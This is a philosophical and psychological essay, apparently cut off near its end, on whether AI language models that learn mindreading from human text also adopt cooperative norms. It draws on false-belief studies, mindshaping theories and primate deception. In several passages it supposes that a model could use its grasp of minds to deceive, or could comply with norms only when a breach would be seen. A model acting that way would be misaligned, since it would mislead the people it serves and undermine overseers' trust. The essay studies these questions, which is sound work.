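# Does an AI that learns mindreading from human text also learn cooperative norms?

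## Mindreading, cooperative norms and learning from text

Mindreading, also called theory of mind, is working out what others believe, want, feel or intend, and using that to predict or explain what they do. A cooperative norm is a standard of conduct, such as honesty, fairness or keeping promises, that a group follows and enforces and that helps its members work together. Someone who sees that another person holds a false belief can use that insight to correct it or to exploit it, and cooperative norms bear on that choice.

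People learn much of their mindreading from each other, as they explain themselves, make excuses, correct one another and keep their promises. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn a comparable skill from human writing, and the leading ones now routinely pass the classic tests for it. It is an open question whether these models also adopt cooperative norms or only learn to predict people, a skill that can be used to deceive as well as to help.

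### The false-belief test

Psychologists usually test for mindreading with a story in which a character believes something that the child knows is false. The belief has to be false because a child could predict what a well-informed character will do from the facts alone. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith used one such story to test autistic children and two comparison groups in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (1985). A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes away. A second doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks where she will look for it. Children pass if they point to the basket. Most children under four point to the box, because they answer from their own knowledge rather than Sally's.

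The design came from Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, whose 1983 abstract appears in the *Theory of Mind* entry of PsychTable, an online catalogue of proposed psychological adaptations. They told each child two such stories. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Forgetting explains little of this, since the four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the object's first location in only about a fifth of cases.

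Wimmer and Perner then continued the story. The character now wants either to tell a friend where the object is or to mislead a rival. He still thinks it is in the first place, so he should send the friend there and the rival to the other place, where the object actually is. Children who had got the belief right also got this right 85% of the time, whatever their age. Once they knew what the character believed, they could work out both the honest plan and the deceitful one. But they were predicting someone else's lie, so the result doesn't show whether they would have lied themselves.

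### Learning to read minds and learning to read print

In *The cultural evolution of mind reading* (2014), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith argued that infants have a simpler capacity, "implicit" mindreading, which lets them accurately anticipate what people will do next. The full adult skill, "explicit" mindreading, lets a person think and talk about what somebody believes. Heyes and Frith argued that children learn it the way they learn to read and write, through instruction from people who already have the skill. Parents mostly give this instruction without knowing it. They arrange a child's surroundings so that the child encounters easy mental states before hard ones, and they explain in passing what words such as "want" and "think" refer to and how wanting and thinking affect what people do.

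Writing is five or six thousand years old, too recent for humans to have evolved genes for reading it. Yet reading depends on specialised brain areas, and its disorders, the dyslexias, are partly heritable. Researchers had taken the same two signs, specialised brain areas and a heritable disorder (autism), as evidence that mindreading is innate. Heyes (2019) points out in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* that these signs cannot settle the matter, because they also appear in reading, which everyone agrees is cultural. She calls such a skill a cognitive gadget, meaning a specialised mental skill that children build by learning from others, without a genetic program for it. Showing that mindreading is also a cognitive gadget still requires evidence about how children learn.

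Some of that evidence comes from twins. At age five, identical twins are no more alike in mindreading than fraternal twins, which suggests that genes explain little of the difference between children in this ability. This doesn't rule out a genetic basis for mindreading, because genes that gave every child the same capacity would produce the same result.

A better test comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children began creating a new sign language in the late 1970s. The first group to use it had very few signs for mental states. Heyes cites a study in which members of this group did worse on a false-belief test than people who learned the language later, when it had more such signs, even though the first group was ten years older. If people learned about minds through introspection, or by testing their own theories against what they saw others do, those extra ten years should have given the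 first group an advantage.

Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four deaf Nicaraguan adults who had no shared language, only gestures worked out with their hearing families. In a task designed to avoid words, each participant first matched a matchbox with a candle or cigarettes, then opened it and found a key inside. When a newcomer came in, the participant could earn a little money by predicting what the newcomer would match the box with. All four predicted a padlock or lockbox, as though the newcomer already knew about the key. They failed a second task, with fake cookies, in the same way. They could easily tell what a person across the table could see, so they had learned something from decades of watching people, but apparently not how to recognize when someone has a false belief.

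The samples are tiny. In one comparison group of eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling, only three passed the matchbox task and four the cookie task, though all had had a full language from birth. On these results, language looks necessary but was plainly not sufficient. Schooling, or dealing with a wide range of people, may matter as well. Research on deaf people elsewhere mostly points the same way. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes deaf children with delayed language who were late to understand false beliefs even in tasks that required very few words. A review, *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, however, includes a case in which deaf young adults took harder tests and neither their signing ability nor the age at which they had learned to sign predicted their scores.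 The format of those tests may have relied on written language.

Among the thesis's critics, Strickland and Jacob observe in *Why reading minds is not like reading words* that nobody has found a society whose healthy adults cannot ascribe beliefs and desires, while many societies have done without writing. The philosopher Armin Schulz makes the same objection in *Explaining Human Mind-Reading*. All cultures read minds but few read books, so a purely cultural account predicts more variation in mindreading than there is. He proposes that evolution supplies some expectations about other minds, while culture supplies tools and institutions that make the remaining guesswork manageable. For example, stories show children whether to look first to a person's character or to their duties, and knowing that a man is the lead hunter narrows down what he is likely to be thinking about when people discuss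 the hunt. The universality of mindreading does not rule out teaching, since every society might need the skill badly enough to pass it on, but it does weaken the comparison with reading print.

In experiments that track where infants look and for how long, some seem to expect a person to act on a false belief well before they can talk about such beliefs. Strickland and Jacob conclude that children have a single mindreading system from the start, and that three-year-olds fail spoken false-belief tests because they cannot suppress their own knowledge or because they misunderstand the point of the question. Heyes thinks general-purpose processes only make it look as if infants ascribe beliefs, while Frith accepts that infants track mental states, but through a separate and faster system.

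The infant evidence has weakened since that exchange. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, published in 2021, found that one influential looking task does not reliably get two-year-olds to anticipate actions, and so cannot test what they understand about beliefs. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) pooled 521 toddlers from many laboratories for a less demanding test of whether their glances differed depending on whether a person knew something. The toddlers' glances did not differ as predicted, though those of 703 adults did. Both results weaken objections that depend on infants having the ability, though neither shows that they lack it.

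Strickland and Jacob's deepest objection is that the thesis is circular. To learn from a teacher, a child must understand that the teacher means to tell them something, which already requires mindreading. Heyes replied that much social learning happens without the learner understanding anyone's intention to teach, so a child could start with less understanding and build on it. She conceded that this bootstrapping superficially looks a lot like circularity. In the same discussion, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber added that he had never seen an account of how a creature with no notion of a representation could learn to represent someone else's beliefs.

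These objections mainly concern the origins of the basic capacity. Conversation could still build much of the explicit skill, and even Schulz's mixed account gives culture a large part in it. If Heyes and Frith are broadly right, children learn about beliefs through conversations that are often also about who broke a promise and whether it was an accident. On one view, children should therefore learn the norms along with the skill, because people become readable by training one another to follow shared norms, a process known as mindshaping. Heyes herself treats norm learning separately. Others expect the skill to serve any purpose its owner has. Language models are a strange new case for these views because they learn from such conversations without having taken part in them.

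### How a language model learns

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Over the whole collection, training reduces the sum of −log p(next word | the words before it). The result is a base model, which continues any text it receives in that text's voice.

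A model trained to predict the next word will do better if it keeps track of who knows what, even though the training objective doesn't refer to minds. This is because much of what people write is about people who are mistaken, jealous, bluffing or sorry. If Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves before someone moves it, "basket" is the better guess for where she will look. The objective also doesn't reward good conduct over bad. A model scores as well for predicting a swindler's letter as for predicting an honest apology, if the words are equally likely to come next.

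Post-training is all training after pretraining. Developers train the model on examples of the behaviour they want, on ratings from people or other models, or on rewards for finished tasks. This turns a base model into an assistant with fairly stable habits. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international expert review, notes that work on improving capabilities increasingly focuses on this stage.

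Children learn mindreading very differently. Heyes thinks that they start with inborn tendencies that make them teachable. They tolerate and enjoy company, and from birth they turn towards faces and voices. A caregiver then talks to the child about the child's own wants and mistakes, usually while the two are doing something together. The child also belongs to a group, so if she lies, her brother may stop trusting her, and she will still have to live with him. During pretraining, a model has no caregiver, no shared activity and no standing in a group to lose. It is trained on millions of excuses, all of them addressed to someone else. Post-training comes closer to correction because the feedback concerns the model's own output, but getting a rating is still very different from losing a brother's trust.

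A model begins with no grasp of belief, so its success on false-belief tests suggests that text contains enough information to build at least a working substitute. This is relevant to Sperber's doubt. It is only weak evidence about how children come to grasp belief, since no child encounters nearly as much language as a model does.

### What "inheriting the norms" could mean

The claim that a language model inherits human norms along with mindreading could mean at least four things, and in ordinary life some of them can be true without the others. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a new member of staff on her first day at a care home, where most of the rules are unwritten. Suppose that a resident with a failing memory paid her for his newspaper this morning, but believes he still owes her and is holding out the coins again. She can see what he believes and why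 he is wrong, and this would make it easy for her to take his money.

A care home worker who finds some coins knows that staff may not keep them. This is norm knowledge, the ability to say or predict what a group approves and forbids. A language model shows norm knowledge when it answers that she should not pocket the coins. A thief who worked in care homes would give the same answer, so the answer doesn't show that the model accepts the norm.

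Her general knowledge does not tell her how this home handles the situation. Staff there never argue with a confused resident; they accept the money and put it in a tin at the front desk for his family to collect. Nobody explains this to her. She learns it by watching colleagues, and from the silence when one of them tells a resident he is wrong. Normative competence is finding out which norms an unfamiliar group enforces by watching and taking part. Pretraining cannot supply the answer here, because the tin may not be mentioned in any text.

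Li and colleagues tested this ability with 50 deliberately arbitrary rules, such as a zigzag queue or a forbidden exit, in a simulated world of cafés and shops. A newcomer had 200 steps to discover the rule while running its own errands. The simulation allowed forbidden moves, but anyone who made one got a red cross that everyone could see. After those 200 steps, the best language model finished its errands without breaking the rule in 55.3% of trials. The models sometimes learned from their own red crosses but made poor use of other people's, whereas the new carer needs to learn from other people's mistakes rather than her own if she wants to avoid a scene.

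*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness. A small model debated exam questions with two others, which refused to engage with it unless its messages followed a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Given only a record of earlier debates, newcomers mostly failed to learn the rule, even when the newcomer was a much stronger model. Adding components designed for learning norms helped, but the newcomer then also copied the others' meaningless quirks, even when copying was penalized. Children copy pointless actions too, because they take them for norms, but they copy less when the actions have another explanation or copying has a drawback.

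Norm compliance is behaving as the norm requires, for whatever reason. The carer who puts the coins in the tin complies whether she does it out of decency or because the manager is standing at the desk. Failing to comply with a norm is different from failing to understand it, so in one condition Li and colleagues told one model the rule to see whether it could follow a norm it did not have to discover.

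On a night shift, no manager is at the desk, the resident will not remember, and nobody counts the coins. If she still puts them in the tin when she is short of money that week, she shows norm commitment, which is complying even when a breach would be beneficial and go unnoticed. Neither experiment could have detected it. In the simulated shops, every breach was publicly marked and lost the newcomer points, and in the debates it lost the newcomer the others' help, so compliance could not distinguish a model committed to the norms from one that only pursued a high score.

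## The view that mindreading and its norms are learned together

Some philosophers hold that people become good mindreaders by learning to live under shared norms. On their account, a child learns to think and act in ways that the people around her can understand, and this in turn helps her understand them. She doesn't first work out how minds function and then learn how to behave. If they are right, an AI that learned mindreading from human text might have learned the norms too.

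### Holding people to what they believe

Most theories treat mindreading as an everyday version of science. An observer watches what someone does, guesses which beliefs and desires led to it, and uses the guess to predict what that person will do next. Defenders of "theory theory" think the observer applies an informal theory of how minds work, while defenders of "simulation theory" think she imagines herself in the other person's place and notes what she would think or do.

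In *Mind-making practices*, the philosopher Victoria McGeer (2015) argues that both accounts leave out most of what people do with such guesses. Suppose a man says that the ice on a lake is too thin to walk on, and then sets off across it. A scientist whose prediction had failed would revise the hypothesis and conclude that the man never believed the ice was too thin. His friends are more likely to shout that he has just said it was. On McGeer's "regulative view", people who ascribe a belief to someone also hold him to it. He should act on the belief, or give it up if the evidence turns against it, and if he does neither he owes the others an explanation.

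McGeer's model for this is chess. A beginner can learn the rules from a book, but she learns to play well by playing against people who correct her. As she improves, she starts to see what her opponent is planning, which someone who can't play will miss, and he starts to see what she is planning. If he makes a move that makes no sense to her, she assumes that one of them has made a mistake, not that he is playing another game, and they work out together whose mistake it was.

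Everyday life has many more norms than chess. For McGeer, the central ones concern what to believe on given evidence, what it is appropriate to want, and what to do in light of one's beliefs and wants. Others concern when fear, gratitude or resentment is fitting and how to show it. People also apply the norms to what they say about themselves. When a man tells his sister that he intends to help her move house on Saturday, he is telling her what she may count on as well as reporting a state he has noticed in himself, and he will normally try to do what he said. If he stays in bed instead, McGeer thinks he should correct the failure by changing what he does, since observing his own mind more closely would not help. On this view, keeping one's word is part of having intentions that other people can read.

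People often fail at this, and McGeer thinks that is why they resent and forgive each other. A person who breaks a promise meets resentment and usually responds with an excuse or an apology. If the other person accepts the apology, both have confirmed that the norm still holds. If people only wanted to predict hypocrites, their anger at them would be strange, since a known hypocrite is fairly easy to predict. In *Enculturating folk-psychologists*, McGeer adds that adults still depend on this kind of support. A competent adult needs only a basic ability to follow the norms, provided she also learns from correction and corrects others.

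McGeer's evidence comes mostly from cases where mindreading works poorly. People have more trouble understanding strangers from a very different culture. Autistic people often find non-autistic people hard to understand, but McGeer points out that the difficulty is mutual. If mindreading were a general instrument for detecting mental states, non-autistic people should be able to use it on autistic people. But simulation theory can explain this mutual difficulty without norms, because someone who reads others by imagining herself in their place will do badly with anyone whose mind works differently. These cases are good evidence that people read similar minds best, but they don't show that norms made those minds similar.

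Animals pose a problem for McGeer's view, since people can predict that a squirrel will run from a dog although nobody has taught the squirrel any norms. She answers that any creature that survives must act more or less rationally, so an observer can work out what it ought to believe and do. But the squirrel complies blindly, while people can state a norm, argue about what it requires, and adjust themselves to fit it. McGeer's distinction between blind compliance and self-regulation will also matter for language models.

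### Explanations that create obligations

In *The Folk Psychological Spiral*, Kristin Andrews (2015) describes how explaining an action changes what the person may do next. She imagines arriving late to a meeting. If she blames the traffic, her colleagues may accept it, but they now know that she is aware of the traffic at that hour, and they will expect her to leave earlier next time. If she instead says that she stopped for coffee because she thought the first agenda items didn't concern her, and her colleagues tell her that they did, she can't use that excuse again either. A failed prediction leads to an explanation, which creates a new expectation that she has to meet.

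Successful predictions have a similar effect. In another of Andrews's examples, Ernie persuades Bert to take a holiday in Bali by predicting that he will love it. Bert does love it, Ernie says "I told you so," and Bert is now under some pressure to keep loving Bali. If Bert turns out to be terrified of the monkeys, he will have to explain himself or leave Ernie confused and a little hurt.

Andrews also doubts that people usually need to think about each other's beliefs. A customer in a grocery store may take a basket or a cart, and she may leave without buying anything, but she shouldn't sing an aria or knock over the tinned tomatoes. Other customers can't predict what she will buy, but they can predict roughly how she will behave because they know what is acceptable in a shop. Andrews argues that this sense of how things should go starts in infancy, when a baby comes to expect milk on nuzzling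 her mother, and that it doesn't require language. A system trained on text would have to learn from language a sense that people start to develop before they can speak.

The expectations in these examples are often not moral. If Putri has drunk tea every morning for a year, her friends will wonder what is wrong if she refuses it one morning. Her habit makes her easier to predict without making her honest or fair. Even if people must share norms to understand each other, it takes a further argument to show that these include the cooperative ones.

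### The tractability argument

The philosopher Matteo Mameli introduced the word "mindshaping" in 2001 for the ways animals, including humans, shape each other's minds. In a 2013 book, Tadeusz Zawidzki used it for a set of evolved mechanisms that make one individual match another, and argued that they are the foundation of human social life. A simple example is how baby rats learn which foods to prefer from smells on their mother's mouth. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* lists several mechanisms that Zawidzki considers uniquely human, including copying even the pointless details of what others do, constant teaching, and elaborate systems of norms and stories backed by pressure to conform.

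Zawidzki's main argument is that mindreading would otherwise be computationally intractable, meaning that it would take far too long to be useful. It has four steps:

1. Anything a person does fits indefinitely many combinations of beliefs and desires. Someone who raises her hand may want to greet a friend, hail a taxi or call a waiter. Any one combination of beliefs and desires also fits indefinitely many actions.
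2. People still predict one another quickly, and accurately enough to coordinate.
3. They can do so because shared norms have already made their minds alike, which lets an observer ignore most of the possibilities.
4. Mindreading therefore depends on mindshaping.

An observer who sees an action *a* can use Bayes' rule to infer which mental state *m* produced it. P(*m* | *a*) is proportional to P(*a* | *m*) × P(*m*), the chance that someone in that state would act this way multiplied by how common the state is. If minds varied without limit, the observer would have to weigh countless improbable states, but norms concentrate the probability on a few. For example, a hand raised towards a waiter in a restaurant nearly always means the same thing, because diners have learned to use the gesture that way.

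Two critics of the argument, Peters and Jacob, mainly doubt its third step. In *The complementarity of mindshaping and mindreading*, Uwe Peters (2018) suggests that stereotypes could narrow the possibilities just as well. Psychological research indicates that many stereotypes are accurate because people notice what is common in a group, rather than because the group comes to conform to the stereotype. Peters concludes that an observer could make fast and fairly reliable guesses without any mindshaping. But the research rules out only one way that mindshaping could make a stereotype accurate, in which an observer's expectation causes the behaviour she expects. Parents and teachers may have made the members of a group alike before anyone formed a stereotype of them.

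In *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?*, Pierre Jacob questions whether mindreading is intractable. He returns to the false-belief task with Sally and her marble. Somebody might have told Sally, while she was out, that Anne had moved the marble, and Sally would then look in the box instead of the basket. Because of such possibilities, Zawidzki suggests that a proper test of the concept of belief would require children to hesitate. Jacob replies that a child may justifiably answer "the basket" without having considered them, much as people may trust their eyes without being able to show that eyesight is reliable.

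But trusting one's eyes is reasonable because eyes are usually reliable, and Zawidzki can say that shared norms make quick guesses about people reliable too. Jacob's reply therefore counts against the claim that mindreading would be impossible without mindshaping, but it doesn't refute the more modest claim that people read each other better because they have trained each other to be alike.

Jacob also raises, but does not pursue, the worry that mindshaping may not shape minds at all if it only makes people behave alike. He quotes the philosopher W. V. Quine, who compared speakers of a language to bushes clipped into the same elephant shape, with quite different twigs inside. The same worry applies to a language model whose answers match those of a decent person.

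### Whether mindshaping needs mindreading

Zawidzki and McGeer think that shaping minds comes first and that reading them builds on it. Peters argues that shaping minds depends just as much on reading them. To ascribe a belief to someone is to judge that she has it, and people can't make themselves judge something true without evidence. If a woman looks doubtful when she claims that a bridge is safe, listeners will hesitate to hold her to the claim, because they consider what she really thinks before they apply any norm to her.

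Peters also cites evidence that people shape others more strongly when they seem to believe what they say. In a 1975 experiment by Miller and colleagues, some children repeatedly heard that they were tidy, and others that they ought to be. The first group littered much less, and the effect lasted. The second group improved moderately, then went back to littering as much as a comparison group. In classroom studies, teachers who were certain that a pupil was exceptionally able influenced that pupil more than teachers who were less sure.

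These studies only partly fit Peters's conclusion. In the littering experiment, the researchers decided which children would hear that they were tidy, so the remark worked without anyone having read the children accurately. It worked because the children could take it as the speaker's honest opinion. The bridge example better supports the claim that shaping a mind requires reading it.

Defenders of mindshaping can answer that it begins with something simpler than ascribing beliefs. In *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly’s “How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind?”* (2013), Zawidzki describes theories on which infants, animals and busy adults use social skills that go beyond generalizing from past behaviour but fall short of ascribing beliefs. A child with such skills could copy adults and respond to their corrections, which would make her more like them and make them easier for her to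 understand. This answer resembles Heyes's reply to the charge of circularity, and it also faces Sperber's doubt about how a child could get from such skills to the idea of a belief.

Peters concludes that mindreading and mindshaping each make the other more effective. This conclusion undermines Zawidzki's and McGeer's claim about which comes first, but it is compatible with children learning the two together. If anything, it links their development more closely, because a child who is poor at either will make slower progress with the other.

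### The Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis

An evolutionary argument also links mindreading to cooperation. In 2007, the psychologists Henrike Moll and Michael Tomasello proposed the "Vygotskian intelligence" hypothesis, named after Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who held that children's higher mental abilities begin in activities with other people. Moll and Tomasello accepted that competition drove much of the evolution of primate social cognition, as the rival Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis holds. But they argued that the distinctively human social skills, such as forming joint goals, attending to something together and telling others things for their benefit, grew out of cooperation.

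Proponents of this view drew on comparisons between chimpanzees and young children. A low-ranking chimpanzee competing for food will go for the piece that a dominant rival can't see, so it takes some account of what the rival sees. Yet when a person helpfully points to the container where food is hidden, chimpanzees mostly fail to use the hint. They do better if the person reaches for the container as though to take the food. Children understand helpful pointing when they are little more than a year old. When an adult suddenly stops playing a shared game, toddlers try to bring the adult back in, but young chimpanzees in a similar experiment did not.

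On this account, joint activity also teaches children about perspectives. Two people looking at a toy together know that they are both looking at it, but they can still see it differently. A child who grasps this is partway to understanding that Sally can be wrong about where her marble is.

Even if cooperation explains why humans have these skills and how children develop them, as the hypothesis claims, people may also use them uncooperatively. A swindler, for example, needs his victim to believe that they share a goal, and he relies on the victim's readiness to treat what he says as helpful.

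### What a model could learn from the record

A language model is exposed to these practices only through text, and the regulative view can lead to opposite conclusions about what the model learned from that text.

The argument for the hopeful conclusion begins with the people who write the text, who have already spent years correcting one another. Their text is full of the pattern Andrews describes, in which a prediction fails, an excuse follows, and the excuse creates new expectations. To predict such text well, a model must use the norms. When a character in a novel arrives an hour late, a model that has learned that latecomers owe an explanation will give a higher probability to "Sorry, the train" than a model that hasn't. When a character breaks a promise made several chapters earlier, the next lines of dialogue make sense only to a reader who remembers the promise. If Zawidzki is right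 that shared norms are what make people predictable, there may be no efficient way to predict people without using those norms.

However, people write a great deal about scandals and quarrels and very little about the many times somebody could have cheated and didn't. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) found that six language models predicted too much punishment for broken norms, and this imbalance may be one reason. Writers also leave out what their readers take for granted, which Andrews thinks is a large part of what makes people understandable.

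Zawidzki himself reaches the sceptical conclusion. He and his co-authors argue that language models still fall short of people in social cognition and in metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. They attribute many of these failures to the models' lack of normative attitudes, with which people distinguish correct from incorrect thoughts and actions and regulate themselves and others accordingly. They see no technical obstacle to building these attitudes in, and think developers have not done so for ethical and political reasons. Developers want tools, they argue, and a system with such attitudes would have a claim to something like the standing of a person.

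McGeer's example of chess players helps explain why having the attitudes might also give an AI standing. Each player corrects the other and accepts correction in return. An assistant that accepts every correction from its user but may never hold the user to anything has only half of that relationship. If it could rightly reproach a user for breaking a promise, the user would owe it an answer, and it would then have a standing that tools lack.

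Leading models pass the classic false-belief tests, so the argument must rest on failures at other tasks. The simulated shops of Li and colleagues are a good candidate, because models there made poor use of the penalties they saw others receive, and normative attitudes should help with reacting to other people's breaches. But a model could also fail at this because it had little practice at such tasks. Models do point out mistakes and retract their own. The two sides disagree about whether models that do this have normative attitudes or only reproduce the behaviour, so the behaviour alone can't settle the question.

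The claim about developers' motives needs a different kind of evidence, about what companies decided and why. Companies may have trained models to give useful answers without ever considering normative attitudes. It is also doubtful that these attitudes would have to come with all the rights of a person. A corporation can sign contracts and pay damages without being able to vote, and a society could hold AI systems to their commitments on similarly limited terms.

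In *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) proposes a way to determine whether a system has normative commitments without first settling what goes on in its mind. Under this proposal, a system has a commitment if it can keep pursuing an aim as well as its constraints allow, even as the constraints change. Suppose an assistant has promised to keep a customer informed and its email stops working. If it finds another way to reach the customer, and another when that fails, it is behaving as though the promise matters in its own right. The test would make the dispute easier to resolve, but a swindler who finds a new trick whenever the old one stops working would also pass. Even if the test showed that a system was committed to something, researchers would still have to establish that the commitment was to a cooperative norm.

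### Representing a norm and obeying it

The tractability argument requires the people being read to follow norms, but the person reading them need not. If diners have all learned to raise a hand when they want the waiter, anyone who knows this can interpret the gesture, even someone who has never eaten in a restaurant and ignores social norms. Mindreading depends on mindshaping in the sense that somebody must have shaped the minds being read.

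This difference is easy to overlook in people because everyone both interprets others and is interpreted by them. The upbringing that teaches a child what others expect of her also trains her to meet those expectations. Pretraining exposes a model to the writing of millions of people who were shaped by others, but trains it only to predict what they wrote. The argument therefore gives good reason to think that a capable model represents human norms, though it gives no reason to think that the model obeys them.

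*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* describes the human capacity for norms as the ability to represent, endorse and enforce them, and treats the motivation to follow a norm for its own sake as part of what a social norm is. Prediction exercises the ability to represent norms. A card cheat needs this ability more than an honest player does, because he has to know exactly what the others will find suspicious. Conversely, Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* points out that someone may understand moral reasons badly and still be disposed to do the right thing.

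A defender of the regulative view might answer that norms are too numerous and too dependent on context to learn as a list. McGeer emphasizes that chess players acquire a practical skill, and perhaps only someone who has lived by a norm knows how to apply it to a new case. This is plausible for unwritten local customs like the care home's tin of coins. But models' success at predicting human responses suggests that wide reading can replace much of the practice for the many norms that people write about. Even when a skill does take practice, someone can learn it without becoming committed to the norms involved, as an actor may need months of rehearsal to play a priest convincingly and remain an atheist.

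Simulation theory connects mindreading and cooperative norms more closely. If a model predicted honest people by running its own honest dispositions, it would have to have those dispositions. But a base model continues a swindler's letter as readily as an honest one, so by the same reasoning it would have to have a swindler's dispositions too. Something other than its ability to simulate must determine which dispositions guide it when it acts for a user.

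According to *Prescriptive ‘selves’ and self-illness ambiguity*, the mindshaping view also holds that people follow shared norms partly to make themselves intelligible, and press others to do the same. Someone who wants partners will therefore avoid behaving in ways nobody can understand. An AI system that depends on people's cooperation would have a similar reason to be predictable. But this reason doesn't apply when a breach would go unnoticed, so it supports norm compliance rather than norm commitment.

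### Norms that do harm

If a model did adopt the norms in its training text, it would adopt bad ones as well as good ones. McGeer acknowledges that the norms by which people understand each other include unjust ones about gender and race. A rule that servants must not look their masters in the eye makes both easier to understand, because everyone present knows what a direct look would mean, but it also keeps the servants subordinate.

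Mindshaping can harm people even when those who do it mean well. *Psychiatry as Mind-shaping* argues that diagnostic categories shape the patients they describe, with harms as well as benefits. A patient who learns what people with her diagnosis are like may begin to see herself that way, and her family may begin to expect it of her. This is a relief for some patients, because their experience now makes sense to other people, but it may narrow what other patients believe they can do.

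The norms also don't have to be kind to people outside the group. A village where nobody will trade with or marry the people across the river may be very cooperative inside. The tractability argument applies to this village too. Its members find one another easy to read because they have had the same training, and they may find the people across the river baffling and so distrust them. If a model learns norms because they make people predictable, there is no reason to expect it to leave out norms against dealing with outsiders.

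## The view that mindreading is a tool for any purpose

On another view, mindreading only makes other people more predictable. People can use those predictions to help others or to cheat them, depending on what they want. In Wimmer and Perner's study, children who grasped a character's false belief could usually predict both his honest plan and his deceitful one. If this view is right, a language model that learns mindreading from human text gains the same all-purpose skill, and any honesty it shows must come from something other than mindreading.

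### Outwitting members of one's own group

In *The social function of intellect*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (1976) was puzzled that apes could solve difficult reasoning problems in laboratories when he had never heard of a wild ape using such reasoning to solve a practical problem. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains did little but eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees fish for termites with probes, but they learn this by trial and error or by copying, which takes less intelligence than they have.

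Humphrey concluded that apes need their intelligence for dealing with each other. An ape benefits from keeping its group together, but also from exploiting and outmanoeuvring the others in it. As in chess, it has to plan ahead against opponents who respond to what it does. If apes that outwit their companions have more offspring, each generation faces cleverer companions and needs more intelligence to outwit them. Humphrey called this a ratchet. He thought it would probably stop when social disputes took up so much time that intelligence became a burden.

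The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis holds that primates evolved intelligence largely to outwit, exploit and form alliances with members of their own group.

Humphrey's own account is gentler than that name suggests. He proposed that the chief role of creative intelligence is to "hold society together", because young apes depend on their elders for protection and knowledge. He also thought the comparison with chess was incomplete, because a good chess player only wants to win, whereas social animals have some "sympathy", a tendency to identify with a partner and partly adopt the partner's goals. So Humphrey supports the claim that social intelligence can serve selfish ends, but he did not think it evolved in purely selfish animals.

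Humphrey admitted that his evidence was thin. The hypothesis predicts that species with more complex societies are more intelligent, but there was no agreed measure of social complexity or intelligence. Wolves and orangutans looked like possible exceptions, because wolves seemed less intelligent than the hypothesis would predict from their societies, and orangutans seemed more intelligent. He wanted a laboratory test in which an animal could reach its goal only by adapting to a partner, perhaps a programmed robot, that kept changing its behaviour in response.

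Whiten and Byrne (1988), in *Tactical deception in primates*, looked for evidence in the field instead. They defined tactical deception as using a normal behavior in an unusual context, so that a familiar companion is likely to misread it to the actor's advantage. They asked 115 primatologists for examples and collected 75 records. In one, a young male baboon saw several adults running to attack him. He stood on his hind legs and stared across the valley, as baboons do when they spot a predator. There was no predator, but the adults stopped to look and did not attack. In another, a juvenile baboon approached an adult female who was feeding and screamed as if she had hit him. The group's adult male ran up, she retreated, and the juvenile ate her food.

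Such tricks may not require any grasp of what others think. The juvenile could have learned that screaming near a feeding adult brings food. Whiten and Byrne found the case of a female hamadryas baboon more convincing. She took 20 minutes to shift about two metres to a place behind a rock, where she groomed a young male. Her group's leader often did not tolerate such grooming, and from where he lay he could see her back but not her hands or her companion. A simple rule such as "move until I can't see him" doesn't explain where she stopped, so she seems to have tracked what he could see, though that is less than tracking what he believed.

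In most cases, Whiten and Byrne could not tell whether the deceiver represented anything in the other animal's mind. They also accepted that anecdotes cannot settle the question, since one observation may be a coincidence and people who expect apes to be clever may notice more cleverness. A larger catalogue, *Cognitive Evolution in Primates*, adjusted for how much researchers had studied each group. It found disproportionately high levels of deception in baboons and especially chimpanzees, and none in strepsirhines, the group that includes lemurs.

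The deceptions also depended on cooperation. The juvenile's scream worked because adult males normally defend the young, and it would have stopped working if he had screamed falsely too often. Puist, a female chimpanzee, sometimes held out her hand after a fight as though to make peace, then grabbed the opponent who took it. Low-ranking apes learned to hesitate when she approached. An ageing male baboon did better by joining alliances of males who challenged a higher-ranking male for a female. He stayed in the background and ran off with her while the higher-ranking male was chasing someone else.

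Whiten and Byrne suggest that deception would seldom be beneficial in species that live in small monogamous families, where the animals cooperate closely. That fits the view that skill makes deception possible, but whether it is worthwhile depends on circumstances. The records also suggest that some ability to track what others see can develop without anyone teaching promises and apologies. But this simpler skill may be separable from cooperative norms even if human mindreading, which depends more on conversation, is not.

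### Signals, mindreading and manipulation

A second evolutionary argument concerns signals such as calls, displays and threats. Searcy and Nowicki (2005) recount in *The Evolution of Animal Communication* that Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in 1978 against the idea that animals signal to share information. Natural selection favours behaviour that benefits the animal itself, so they expected signals to serve the signaller by influencing what the receiver does. They thought any information a signal conveyed was likely to be false. The ethologist Robert Hinde objected that they had misrepresented earlier researchers, who had never claimed that signals reveal exactly what an animal will do next.

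There is also a limit to how far signals can mislead. If heeding a signal usually harmed receivers, selection would favour those that ignored it, and the signal would stop working. Searcy and Nowicki therefore expect lasting signals to be "honest on average", meaning that receivers do better heeding them than ignoring them. A bird can scare rivals away from food with a false alarm only because most alarms are true.

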